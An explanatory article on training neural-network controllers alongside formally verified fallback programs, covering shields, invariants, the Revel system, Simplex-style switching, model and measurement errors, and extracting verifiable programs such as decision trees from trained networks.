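# Training a neural controller together with a verified program

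## Why pair a neural network with a simpler program?

A controller is the part of a machine that selects the machine's next action, many times a second. In a car with cruise control, it sets the acceleration. Engineers can write a controller by hand as a short program, or they can train a neural network to do the job. A well-trained network often performs better, but engineers can often prove that a short program never causes a crash, which is much harder to prove for a network.

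A controller can use both a neural network and a simpler program. At every step, the network proposes an action, and a test called the monitor checks whether the machine may carry it out. If the action fails the test, the program acts instead. The monitor and program together form a shield, though some authors use that word for the program alone. The network and shield together form a combined controller. In most designs of this kind, engineers build the shield before training starts and don't change it afterwards. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents a system, Revel, that updates the program as the network learns. The reasons for updating it lie in how controllers learn and in what a proof about a controller requires.

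### Learning to follow a car

Reinforcement learning means learning a behaviour by trial and error. Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks. In one of them, adaptive cruise control, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, while the lead car speeds up and brakes unpredictably.

The distance between the cars and their relative speed make up the state. The action is the acceleration that the following car applies. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. After every action the state changes and the learner receives a cost, a number that in a task like this one grows with the gap between the cars. (Many papers count rewards instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) The learner looks for the policy π with the lowest expected total

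J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where cᵢ is the cost at step i and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value.

When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Policy gradient methods change all the weights a little at a time, in the direction that lowers J. Finding that direction looks as if it should require a formula for how the cars move, which the learner does not have. The policy gradient theorem removes the need for one:

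∇J(π) = E[∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected long-run cost of taking that action and then following the same policy. The learner can estimate the right-hand side by driving and keeping records. If hard braking at a certain distance has led to a long-run cost of 12 and gentle braking to a cost of 8, the next update makes gentle braking more probable at that distance. The car then drives again with the new weights, and this cycle repeats for thousands of rounds.

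Training on a real road is dangerous because the expectation in the formula is taken over states and actions that the current policy produces. The network learns the consequences of braking late by doing it. Crashes during training are harmless in a simulator, but on a road they do real damage, even if the final policy is good. One of the Revel tasks isolates the problem of unsafe behavior during training. A robot has to reach a goal, and the forbidden region lies off to one side, where even an algorithm that ignores safety should end up with a path that avoids it. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard learning algorithm, still averaged 12.4 violations per training run while finding that path.

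In *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, Anderson (2023) treats learning as the sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₙ that the machine executes during training, and requires every policy to be safe. Learning is called verified exploration if each policy comes with a proof of safety.

### What counts as safe

Adding a large penalty for each crash helps, but minimising J can still favour driving that risks a crash. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a certain way of driving leads to a crash once in 10,000 trips. The expected penalty is 0.1 per trip. If driving that way reduces the following-distance term of J by 0.2 per trip, a learner that minimises J correctly will drive that way. A larger penalty makes this less likely, but J still trades crashes against following distance. No penalty can fix a second problem, which is that the learner has seen only finitely many states and the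 training procedure doesn't guarantee how the network behaves between them.

Anderson and colleagues gave DDPG a penalty of this kind. They also tried constrained policy optimization (CPO), a safe-learning algorithm that limits the expected number of violations to a threshold instead of adding it to the cost. Each algorithm broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. In car following, DDPG averaged 4 violations per training run and CPO averaged 673, although the experimenters had lowered CPO's tolerance setting from 25 to 1. Five runs per algorithm are too few to show how often such methods fail in general, but they do show that these failures happen in practice.

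CPO's threshold reflects a common definition of safety. Let C(π) be the probability that a run under policy π reaches an unsafe state. Most work on safe learning asks for C(π) ≤ δ for some small δ, or puts a similar limit on an average. Under such a limit, the expected number of failures can still grow with the number of runs. With δ = 0.001, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips should expect up to ten crashes. Anderson and colleagues argue that in fields such as autonomous robotics a single unlikely failure can trigger a chain of others, with high human and financial losses, and that some applications therefore need a worst-case guarantee. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that industry standards in safety-critical fields require strong evidence of safety before deployment, and that such evidence is hard to provide for learning algorithms.

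Worst-case safety ignores how likely each outcome is. It relies on a worst-case model, a function P# that gives, for each state s and action a, a set P#(s, a) containing every next state that could occur. In the car-following task, the lead car draws its acceleration at random from a bell curve with the tails cut off, so the set has to include the next states that result from every acceleration between the two cut-offs. With an ordinary bell curve, every acceleration would have some tiny probability, so the model would have to account for all of them, and no following distance would be safe.

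A policy is safe in the worst case if no sequence of events that P# allows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. There are infinitely many such sequences, and they have no fixed length, so nobody can check them one by one. Verifiers look for an invariant instead. This is a set of states φ such that:

1. φ contains all the starting states;
2. from any state in φ, the policy's action leads only to states in φ, whatever P# allows to happen;
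3. φ contains no unsafe state.

The system starts inside φ, each step keeps it inside φ, and nothing inside φ is unsafe, so it stays safe for as long as it runs.

The second condition is the difficult one, because a state can be harmless in itself even though failure can no longer be avoided. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. An invariant excludes the edge and every combination of speed and distance from which the car can no longer stop in time.

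### Checking a rule and checking a network

Verifying the second condition means reasoning about infinitely many states at once. The usual tool is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. The verifier replaces the states with a simple shape that contains all of them, such as a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. It then computes where one step of the system can take that shape. If the resulting shapes contain no unsafe states, no real run reaches one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the shapes may include states that the system never visits.

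A small calculation shows both the power of the method and its weakness. Anderson describes a car on a straight road with a speed limit of 1, whose speed v changes at each step according to

v′ = v + 0.1a + ε,

where a is the acceleration and ε is an unknown disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01. Suppose a program sets a = 5(0.8 − v), which pulls the speed towards 0.8, and suppose the car starts at some speed between 0 and 0.9. Putting the rule into the equation gives

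v′ = 0.5v + 0.4 + ε.

If the current speed is between 0 and 0.9, the lowest possible next speed is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39, and the highest is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.86. The next speed is therefore also between 0 and 0.9. Since this interval contains the starting speeds, the speed never leaves it, which makes the interval an invariant. It contains no speed above the limit, so these two calculations prove that no run of any length exceeds the limit.

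Now suppose the verifier uses a cruder method, finding bounds for the acceleration term first and then adding them to the bounds for the speed. For v between 0 and 0.9, the term 0.1a lies between −0.05 and 0.4. Adding the two intervals and the disturbance puts the next speed between −0.06 and 1.31. The upper end is over the limit, so the proof fails, even though the car has not changed. Treating the intervals separately loses the connection between speed and acceleration, so the calculation includes an impossible case in which the car travels at 0.9 but accelerates as though it were standing still.

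With a linear rule, the verifier can keep that connection exactly, because putting a linear rule into a linear equation of motion gives another linear equation. A piecewise linear program, which applies different linear rules in different regions of the state space, adds only a few more cases. In the most common type of neural network, however, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Every unit therefore adds a kink, and the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The verifier can analyze the pieces one at a time, which quickly takes too long, or cover many of them with a single shape, which loses connections as the second calculation did.

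A controller also runs in a closed loop. Its action changes the state, and the new state is its next input, so an error in the bounds at one step carries into the next. The shape used for the bounds can add error by itself, which is called the wrapping effect. If you turn a square by 45 degrees and draw the smallest upright square around it, the new square is about 1.4 times as wide. Ten rounds of this make the square 32 times as wide, even though the set of real states has not grown. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in early verifiers for neural controllers. Those tools enclosed the network's possible outputs in boxes and passed the boxes to existing software for the physical system, and the errors compounded. Later tools use tighter shapes, but they still succeed mostly in small simulated settings,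 such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and they need accurate models of the system.

When a proof is part of a training loop, its speed matters as much as its precision, because every update produces a new network. In a one-sentence remark on related work, a 2020 paper by Anderson and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art techniques had failed to verify any of its benchmark networks within half an hour. Checking a thousand networks at half an hour each would take about three weeks, even if every check succeeded. Verifiers have improved since then, but this slowness explains why Anderson and colleagues paired the network with a simpler program.

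### The trusted fallback

Control engineers dealt with untrustworthy components long before those components were neural networks. In the 1990s, they worried about new software. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented a technology from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing a control system's software while the system runs. Lui Sha, a co-author of that article, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, the 2001 paper describes a system that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, and the same idea can be used outside control to combine two algorithms so that the result is as safe as the first and has the features of the second. The lecture slides *Simplicity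 to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, show the pattern as a simple fallback, a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, and a safety check with the logic for switching between them. A shielded controller follows this pattern, with a neural network as the complex subsystem.

Pairing a neural network with a simpler program is attractive because the safety argument does not depend on the network's internals, which may include a million weights that nobody understands.

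Alshiekh and colleagues built such protection into reinforcement learning, so that it covers training as well as later use. Their shield needs a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". It also needs a coarse, finite-state model of the environment that covers everything the real environment can do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. At each turn the environment moves and the controller responds, and the controller loses if an unsafe state is ever reached. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of this region.

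Such a shield can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both positions, the shield is meant to forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety, which Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. The coarse model can leave out anything irrelevant to the safety requirement, so even for a complicated machine, the shield may take fairly little computation to construct.

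Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used mathematical proof to reach a similar arrangement. Before learning starts, they prove that a range of control choices is safe, and during learning the agent stays within that range as long as the world behaves as the model predicts. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows why the range is important with the example of car following, where always braking would be safe but would make the car impossible to sell. A proof that covers many actions lets a network learn to balance braking against other aims. Fulton and Platzer proved that learning under their scheme preserves the safety guarantee, and in a simple model of adaptive cruise control they found that it also preserves the performance benefits of learning. They cautioned that verification gives confidence only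 if reality matches the verified model, and that even the best models are incomplete.

Both of these shields are static, meaning that the safe choices are fixed before the learner starts training. Static shields are still in use. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user generates a model of a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and then trains a learner behind a mask that blocks the risky actions. Keeping the shield separate from the learner has practical advantages even when the shield changes. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is updated as data come in, but it stays outside the learner's update rule, so an engineer can pair it with any learning algorithm.

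### What a static shield misses

Anderson and colleagues object that monitors built in advance are "blind to the internal state of the learner", and that a fixed set of permissions can needlessly limit exploration and performance.

A shield designed for minimum interference blocks only the actions that endanger safety, so it would gain very little from knowing the learner better if a computer could work out the whole winning region. That is realistic for a model with a manageable number of states and actions, though the result is only as permissive as the coarse model allows. Distances, speeds and accelerations vary continuously, and for them the full set of winning states usually can't be computed. A verifier can instead find an invariant for one particular program. The monitor then admits only actions that keep the system inside that invariant, so the program's limitations also limit the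 network.

In car following, a program that only brakes gently needs a long gap to stop in, so its invariant excludes every state with a short gap. A network may have learned to brake late and hard safely, but the shield will still override it at the distance the program needs for gentle braking. The sample runs that Anderson and colleagues plotted for this task look much like this. The policy with the static shield slowed down first, while the Revel policy closed the gap faster, braked later and still did not crash. These are single runs, chosen because they are easy to draw, so they only illustrate the problem.

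The solution is to let the program change too. In his dissertation, Anderson describes the core idea as developing the network together with a traditional program that tries to achieve the same goal. The program is meant to be easy to verify, and he does not expect it to perform as well as the network. Unlike a program that only brakes in emergencies, one that also tries to follow the lead car closely can adopt some of what the network has discovered, such as braking later and harder. The verifier then finds an invariant for the improved program, and once the monitor uses that invariant, the network may enter states that were previously off limits. In the Revel experiments, this update happened five times in each training run, at even intervals.

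## Why is the combined controller safe whatever the network does?

Revel's network changes with every round of training, and nobody verifies any of its versions. The combined controller is still safe because the monitor accepts an action only if the program could safely take over afterwards.

### The switching rule and its proof

Let f be the network, g the program and φ the program's invariant. In state s, the network proposes the action f(s), and the worst-case model gives the set P#(s, f(s)) of all states that could come next. Anderson and colleagues define the combined controller h by one rule:

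h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The machine carries out the network's action if every possible next state lies in the invariant, and the program's action otherwise.

The proof is by induction on the steps. The machine starts in φ, because φ contains all the starting states. Now suppose the machine is in φ at some later step.

- If the network's action passes the check, every next state that the model allows is in φ, because the monitor has just checked exactly that.
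- If the action fails the check, the program acts. From a state in φ the program's action leads only to states in φ, because φ is an invariant of the program.

Either way, the machine is still in φ one step later, so it never leaves φ. Since φ contains no unsafe state, the machine never reaches one.

This argument does not depend on how the network chose its action. The network's weights could be random or tampered with, and they may change between steps. A single proof about g and φ therefore covers every network that a training run produces, which is how Revel achieves verified exploration without verifying a network. The proof also covers a network that samples its actions at random, provided the monitor checks the sampled action.

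The rule is stricter than a check that the next state is not itself unsafe. That check alone would not stop the car in the cliff example in time. Anderson gives the general requirement that a monitor may accept an action only if the machine would stay safe with the program in control from the next step onwards. Checking that all the next states lie in φ is one way to ensure this.

A monitor of this kind may refuse a safe action, because φ need not contain every state from which the program could recover, but it never accepts an action that could lead to an unsafe state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses the same asymmetry to define a family of methods. The provably safe actions are a subset of the safe ones, and every method in the family relies on there always being at least one provably safe action.

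The older Simplex pattern does not specify what to check. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case. An invariant determines the rule automatically, though someone still has to find the invariant.

### A car with a speed limit

Take the car on a straight road again, for which v′ = v + 0.1a + e, the disturbance e lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the speed limit is 1. This time the car starts at speed 0 and the program is a = 5(0.6 − v), which pulls the speed towards 0.6. Putting the program into the equation gives

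v′ = 0.5v + 0.3 + e.

If the current speed is between 0 and 0.62, the lowest possible next speed is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29, and the highest is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.62. The program therefore keeps the speed between 0 and 0.62. This range also contains the starting speed and no speed above the limit, so it is an invariant.

The monitor only has to check that v + 0.1a − 0.01 is at least 0 and that v + 0.1a + 0.01 is at most 0.62. When the car is standing still, the network may choose any acceleration from 0.1 to 6.1. An acceleration of 6.1 brings the car to a speed of about 0.61 in a single step, while the program's choice of 3 brings it to about 0.3. The proof therefore still holds when the network accelerates the car much harder than the program would.

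Suppose the network is broken and outputs an acceleration of 100 at every step. The monitor rejects it every time, so the car drives exactly as it would under the program alone. The combined controller is as safe as the program, but it can perform worse, because a network can drive badly without ever failing the monitor's check. From a standstill, for example, a = 0.1 leads to a speed between 0 and 0.02, which the monitor accepts. A network that keeps targeting a speed of 0.01 will hold the car at a crawl forever, and the program will never take over.

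Suppose the network proposes a = 0.5 at v = 0.6. The next speed would be between 0.64 and 0.66, which is far below the limit but outside the invariant, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the program chooses a = 0 instead. Because the program is so cautious, the proof limits the network to aiming for at most 0.61, barely more than the program's 0.6, although it could safely aim for 0.99.

The loss comes from the choice of invariant. From a speed of 0.66, the program would bring the car back to at most 0.64 in one step. Even from a speed of 1, the next speed would be at most 0.81. The range from 0 to 1 is therefore also an invariant of the program, and a monitor that used it would let the network aim for 0.99. A verifier arrives at the narrow range if it starts from the initial states and follows the program forward, as Anderson and colleagues describe. The resulting invariant covers little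 more than the states the program itself might visit, so a conservative program gets a narrow invariant.

Searching for a larger invariant helps only if the program can recover from the extra states. The program in this example can, because it brakes as hard as it needs to. The car-following program brakes gently, so it cannot recover from a short gap.

Providing several programs can loosen the restriction. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a delivery robot two simple fallback controllers for following a path. One drives at up to 1 metre per second and the other at up to 1.5, and the slower one can recover from a larger set of states. In simulations with a deliberately faulty main controller, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when the monitor stepped in. With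 only one of the fallbacks available, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, so having both let the robot stray only slightly further before the monitor stepped in.

### Safe for a limited number of steps

The proof above holds for runs of any length. In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues used a weaker version, in which the combined controller cannot break the safety rule within a fixed number of steps, T, of any state in φ. Training episodes lasted at most 100 steps in six of the ten tasks and at most 200 in the other four.

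A program that always sets a = 0 is provably safe for T = 100 steps, but not forever. The speed equation becomes v′ = v + e, so the speed can rise by up to 0.01 per step. A car that starts at 0 has a speed of at most 1 after 100 steps, but one step later its speed could be 1.01, which is unsafe. No invariant can prove this program safe forever, because any set that contains 0 and that the speed never leaves must also contain 0.01, 0.02 and eventually 1.01.

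A monitor can work even if the program is guaranteed to stay safe for only a limited time. Let φ be the set of states from which the program stays safe for at least T steps. When the monitor accepts an action, the machine moves to a state in φ, so the program could keep it safe for at least T more steps. If the monitor refuses, the program acts instead, and the number of guaranteed steps falls by one. The machine starts in φ, so it stays safe for at least the first T steps.

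For an episode of at most T steps, a proof that covers T steps is as good as an unlimited one, because by the time the guarantee could expire, the episode is over and the simulator has reset the machine to a starting state. A car on a road isn't reset, so if the monitor refuses the network T times in a row, the guarantee expires while the program is in control, and there is no other controller to take over. A machine that acts twenty times a second takes 100 steps in five seconds.

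A check over a limited number of steps can guarantee safety with no time limit if it ends in states where the machine can remain safely forever. Krasowski and colleagues describe a check that predicts all the reachable states up to some horizon and requires the last of them to lie in a set of such states, called a safe terminal set. For a car, this might be the set of states in which it is parked off the road. Without a terminal set, the check guarantees safety only up to the horizon.

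Some researchers accept a limited guarantee even on real hardware. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) assess safety over a finite horizon, following what they describe as standard practice in flight and automotive verification. Their guarantee is also probabilistic rather than worst-case. They test a network in randomly drawn simulated scenarios and guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the probability of failure in such a scenario is below a chosen bound. The network needs no verified program to back it up, but the guarantee allows rare crashes.

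### When the model is wrong

Since the induction is valid, the combined controller can reach an unsafe state only if one of the induction's premises is false. The premise that fails most easily is that the worst-case model includes everything that can really happen.

Anderson and colleagues built their models by hand from the physics of each task. Where the physics involved a curve such as a sine, they bounded it above and below with straight lines. A designer can compare such bounds with the equations that generate the motion in a simulator, but nobody has the exact equations of a physical machine. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe methods do not apply to a system if no model covers its safety-relevant behaviour.

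In the speed example, suppose gusts of wind push e up to 0.05, five times what the model allows. From a speed of 0.62, the program can then take the car to 0.66, which is outside the invariant, so the proof no longer applies. With the narrow invariant this is harmless, because the speed still never exceeds 0.7. With the wide invariant, the network may choose an action that would bring the speed to 0.99, and a gust can raise it to 1.04. The wide invariant improves performance by using the margin that would have protected against errors in the model.

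Jäger and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, and they repeatedly injected a fault into the main controller. In the first set of tests, the simulation used the same equations as the proof, and the fault reversed the steering for three seconds. The monitor predicted only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, as the theory predicts.

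They then ran the system in a more detailed simulator, which added wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on the real robot. On circular paths, the largest deviations in metres were as follows.

| Steps the monitor looks ahead | Detailed simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A check that was provably sufficient under the model let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. Looking 15 steps ahead solved the problem in practice, but that number was found by trial and error and has no proof behind it. With this lookahead, the fallback controllers took control 70 times on the real robot without a violation. If the interventions were independent, this record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per intervention. With a 10-step lookahead, all the violations occurred in the setup with two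 fallback controllers, which had given the robot more freedom in simulation. Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to moments when the system switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery.

The same team also tested the shield with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The network drove an urban test track three times, with the monitor looking 12 steps ahead. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most. This is encouraging, but the network drove well enough that the shield rarely had to intervene.

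A controller can detect that its model has failed. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use a second kind of monitor that checks whether the step just taken fits the model. In the speed example, this monitor would compute v′ − v − 0.1a and check that the result lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the car coasts (a = 0) at 0.6 and the next reading is 0.64, the result is 0.04, so the model is wrong. But the monitor detects the failure only after the step, when the machine may already be in a state from which the program cannot recover.

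For this reason Fulton and Platzer start with a set of models instead of one. At each step, the learner may take only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and it discards any model that contradicts what it has just observed. The proof is again an induction, and it assumes that one of the models is accurate. Observations never contradict that model, so the learner never discards it and takes only actions that are safe under it. One variant of the method favours actions whose outcomes will distinguish between the models, because discarding models gives the learner more freedom.

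They tested this in a simulated car-following task in which an unknown factor scaled the acceleration. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method caused no crashes, while their earlier method with a single model caused 204. The new method also collected more reward.

The guarantee still holds only if at least one model in the set is right and there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining models. The second condition can fail if the models disagree strongly, for example if one describes dry asphalt and another describes ice. Designers can also learn a model from data, but the guarantees then usually hold only with some probability.

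### Wrong rules, wrong readings and late answers

A proof covers only the states that someone has declared unsafe. In the speed example these are the speeds above 1, so a car that obeys the limit while driving into a wall counts as safe. Jäger's robot had to stay within a metre of its path, but this requirement doesn't prevent it from hitting a pedestrian on the path. Anderson and colleagues warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write, and that inexpert users may feel "an unwarranted sense of security".

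Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. In temporal logic, the rule should be "always (if the room is occupied, the robot is not in it)". If the brackets are misplaced, it becomes "if the room is always occupied, the robot is not in it". This version forbids nothing if the room is ever free, so the robot could walk into a meeting. A verifier would prove either version equally well.

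Krasowski and colleagues report that, in practice, designers often weaken the safety rule to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions that other road users cause. That is reasonable, since no controller can stop another driver from hitting a parked car, but it means that a vehicle that has been proved safe can still be in an accident.

The monitor also needs a measurement of the current state, and the proof assumes that this measurement is exact or that its error has a known bound. If the speedometer reads 0.55 when the true speed is 0.6, the monitor calculates that a = 0.6 will give a next speed of at most 0.62 and accepts it. The true speed could then rise to 0.67.

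The proof can allow for a reading error of known size. If the reading may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the acceleration the program chooses can change the next speed by up to 0.025 more than planned, and the range from 0 to 0.67 becomes an invariant. The monitor must then check each action against every speed compatible with the reading. Fulton and Platzer describe an automatic procedure that adds such a disturbance to a model and adjusts both the controller and its proof to match.

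The monitor on Jäger and colleagues' robot estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. With many waypoints, it filters out sensor noise but can underestimate a sudden bend and miss a danger. With fewer, it reacts to noise and intervenes unnecessarily. On the real robot, they chose the larger number to avoid these unnecessary interventions.

Errors in perception are particularly dangerous because the network, the monitor and the program usually all use the same estimate of the state. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs an untrusted component with a simple, verifiable one within perception itself. It argues for combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensors, because copies of one learned component are likely to share its faults.

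Finally, the check has to finish before the machine needs its next action. If it doesn't, the machine can treat the missing answer as a refusal and let the program act. The proof still holds because the program's action is safe from any state in φ, regardless of the monitor's answer. This works only if the program's action is ready in time, and the worst-case model has to include any delay between measuring the state and acting on it.

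On the delivery robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst over 81,749 decisions, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. The slowest check took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and the test doesn't rule out even slower checks later. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap.

The check was so fast because the team did the slow computations beforehand. Verifying one configuration of the fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they compared 24 configurations. For machines with complicated dynamics, calculating the reachable states precisely usually takes too long to do between two control steps.

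### Replacing a refused action or correcting it

When the network's action fails the check, the rule uses the program's action instead. An alternative, called action projection, is to execute the safe action closest to the network's proposal. In the speed example, at v = 0.6, the network proposes a = 0.5. The rule replaces this with the program's a = 0, while projection would use a = 0.1, the nearest action that passes the check.

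Both methods are safe because every possible next state after the substitute action lies in φ. A nearest safe action always exists if there is a verified program in the background, because the program's own action is one candidate. Correction stays closer to the network's proposed action, which matters most when the program's action is very different, such as an emergency stop when the speed is only slightly too high.

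The disadvantage is that the controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In the speed example this takes one subtraction. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, computers can often solve the problem quickly and reliably. Jäger and colleagues point out that in other cases it is difficult to guarantee a solution within the control period, and that a solver that fails or runs late can compromise safety. They also describe chattering, in which small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set switch the correction on and off many times a second, which wears out motors and brakes.

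A third possibility is to execute a weighted average of the two controllers' actions, with more weight on the program as danger approaches. The motion is smoother, but safety is harder to prove because an average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the network steers left around a tree and the program steers right, the average goes straight into the tree.

Correction also affects learning. At v = 0.6, proposals of 0.5, 5 and 50 would all become 0.1 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that 0.5 was closest to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Replacement has a similar effect in this example, since all three proposals would become 0.

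Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. They also included a version in which the network can choose only from safe actions. None of the methods caused a safety violation, and replacement performed best on average, although it is comparatively simple to build. In balancing tasks, however, a safe action usually serves the goal as well, so the result may not hold for tasks such as driving, where the safest action is often to stop.

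## Can the program be written after the network has been trained?

A shield needs a program and an invariant. An engineer who writes the program by hand has no reason to expect its invariant to contain the states a trained network tends to reach. An alternative is to train the network first, in the ordinary way, and then derive the program from it. A year before Revel, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) built a system that does this in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. The system treats the trained network as an oracle whose action it can look up in any state, and uses those actions to search for a program that behaves similarly and has a safety proof.

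### Copying a network into a decision tree

A year earlier, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) copied networks into decision trees, which select an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Its algorithm, VIPER, builds on an older imitation method, DAgger, in which the copy controls the machine and the network labels every visited state with the action it would have taken. The copy then trains on all the labels collected so far, so it also learns what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

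DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad. VIPER gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network stays in control, and the minimum is the expected reward after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, almost any paddle movement is harmless while the ball is far away, so those states get little weight. Just before the ball arrives, a wrong movement loses the point. This weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, and DAgger needed 7,967. (*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.)

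Small trees are easy to verify. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that won every test game, but the verifier found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the copying had introduced the error. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the tree by hand, and the verifier then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

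VIPER's tree replaces the network, so if the tree performs worse, the machine does too. If the verifier finds a fault, somebody has to repair the tree. Zhu and colleagues instead kept the network as the controller and made verification part of the search for the program.

### Searching for a rule and its proof

The search begins with a template, which is a program with blanks for the numbers. For a system with two state variables x and y, the template might be

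P(x, y) = θ₁x + θ₂y,

and the search has to find θ₁ and θ₂. It tries out values in simulated runs and adds up a penalty over the states in each run. In a safe state, the penalty is the distance between the program's action and the network's. In an unsafe state, it is a large constant. The values with the lowest total give a program that stays close to the network except where imitation would be dangerous.

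Simulated runs prove nothing about the states they miss, so a verifier then looks for an invariant. It uses a second template, a polynomial E with unknown coefficients, and takes φ to be the set of states where E is at most 0. The coefficients have to satisfy three conditions:

1. E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state;
2. E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state;
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program can take the system from s to s′ in one step.

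E starts at or below 0 and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. These conditions are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. This makes them convenient for a computer, because solvers for convex problems do not get stuck at an answer that is only the best among nearby ones.

Often no single rule works for all starting states. Zhu and colleagues' system then uses a version of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique in which each case that a candidate fails to cover becomes the starting point for the next candidate.

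1. A solver finds a starting state that no stored invariant covers.
2. The system draws a box around that state, at first large enough to include all the starting states, and searches for a rule that imitates the network from the starting states in the box.
3. The verifier looks for an invariant that proves this rule safe from those states.
4. If it finds none, the system halves the box and returns to step 2. If it finds one, the system stores the rule with its invariant and returns to step 1.

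The loop ends when the stored invariants cover all the starting states. The finished program checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching rule. If several contain it, the program uses the earliest stored rule. Each rule keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the system never leaves the union of the invariants. The monitor uses this union as φ.

The loop may also run forever, because the box can keep shrinking without success. Zhu and colleagues suggest the likely cause is either that the network is unsafe from the sampled state, which would make it a bad model to imitate, or that the template is too simple.

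### An example with two rules

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with a position x and a velocity y:

x′ = y and y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The prime marks a rate of change, and a is the controller's action. The system starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is outside −5 to 5.

The loop first sampled the state (−0.46, −0.36) and eventually found the rule 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant given by a degree-4 polynomial. This invariant left out some starting states, including (2.249, 2), where the polynomial is about 1,129. The solver returned that state as a counterexample. Starting from there, the loop found a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose polynomial is about −164 at the same point.

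The first rule is still needed. At the starting state (−2.5, 2), the first polynomial is about −62 and the second is about 105, so only the first invariant contains this state. Together the two invariants cover all the starting states, and the loop stopped with a program of two branches.

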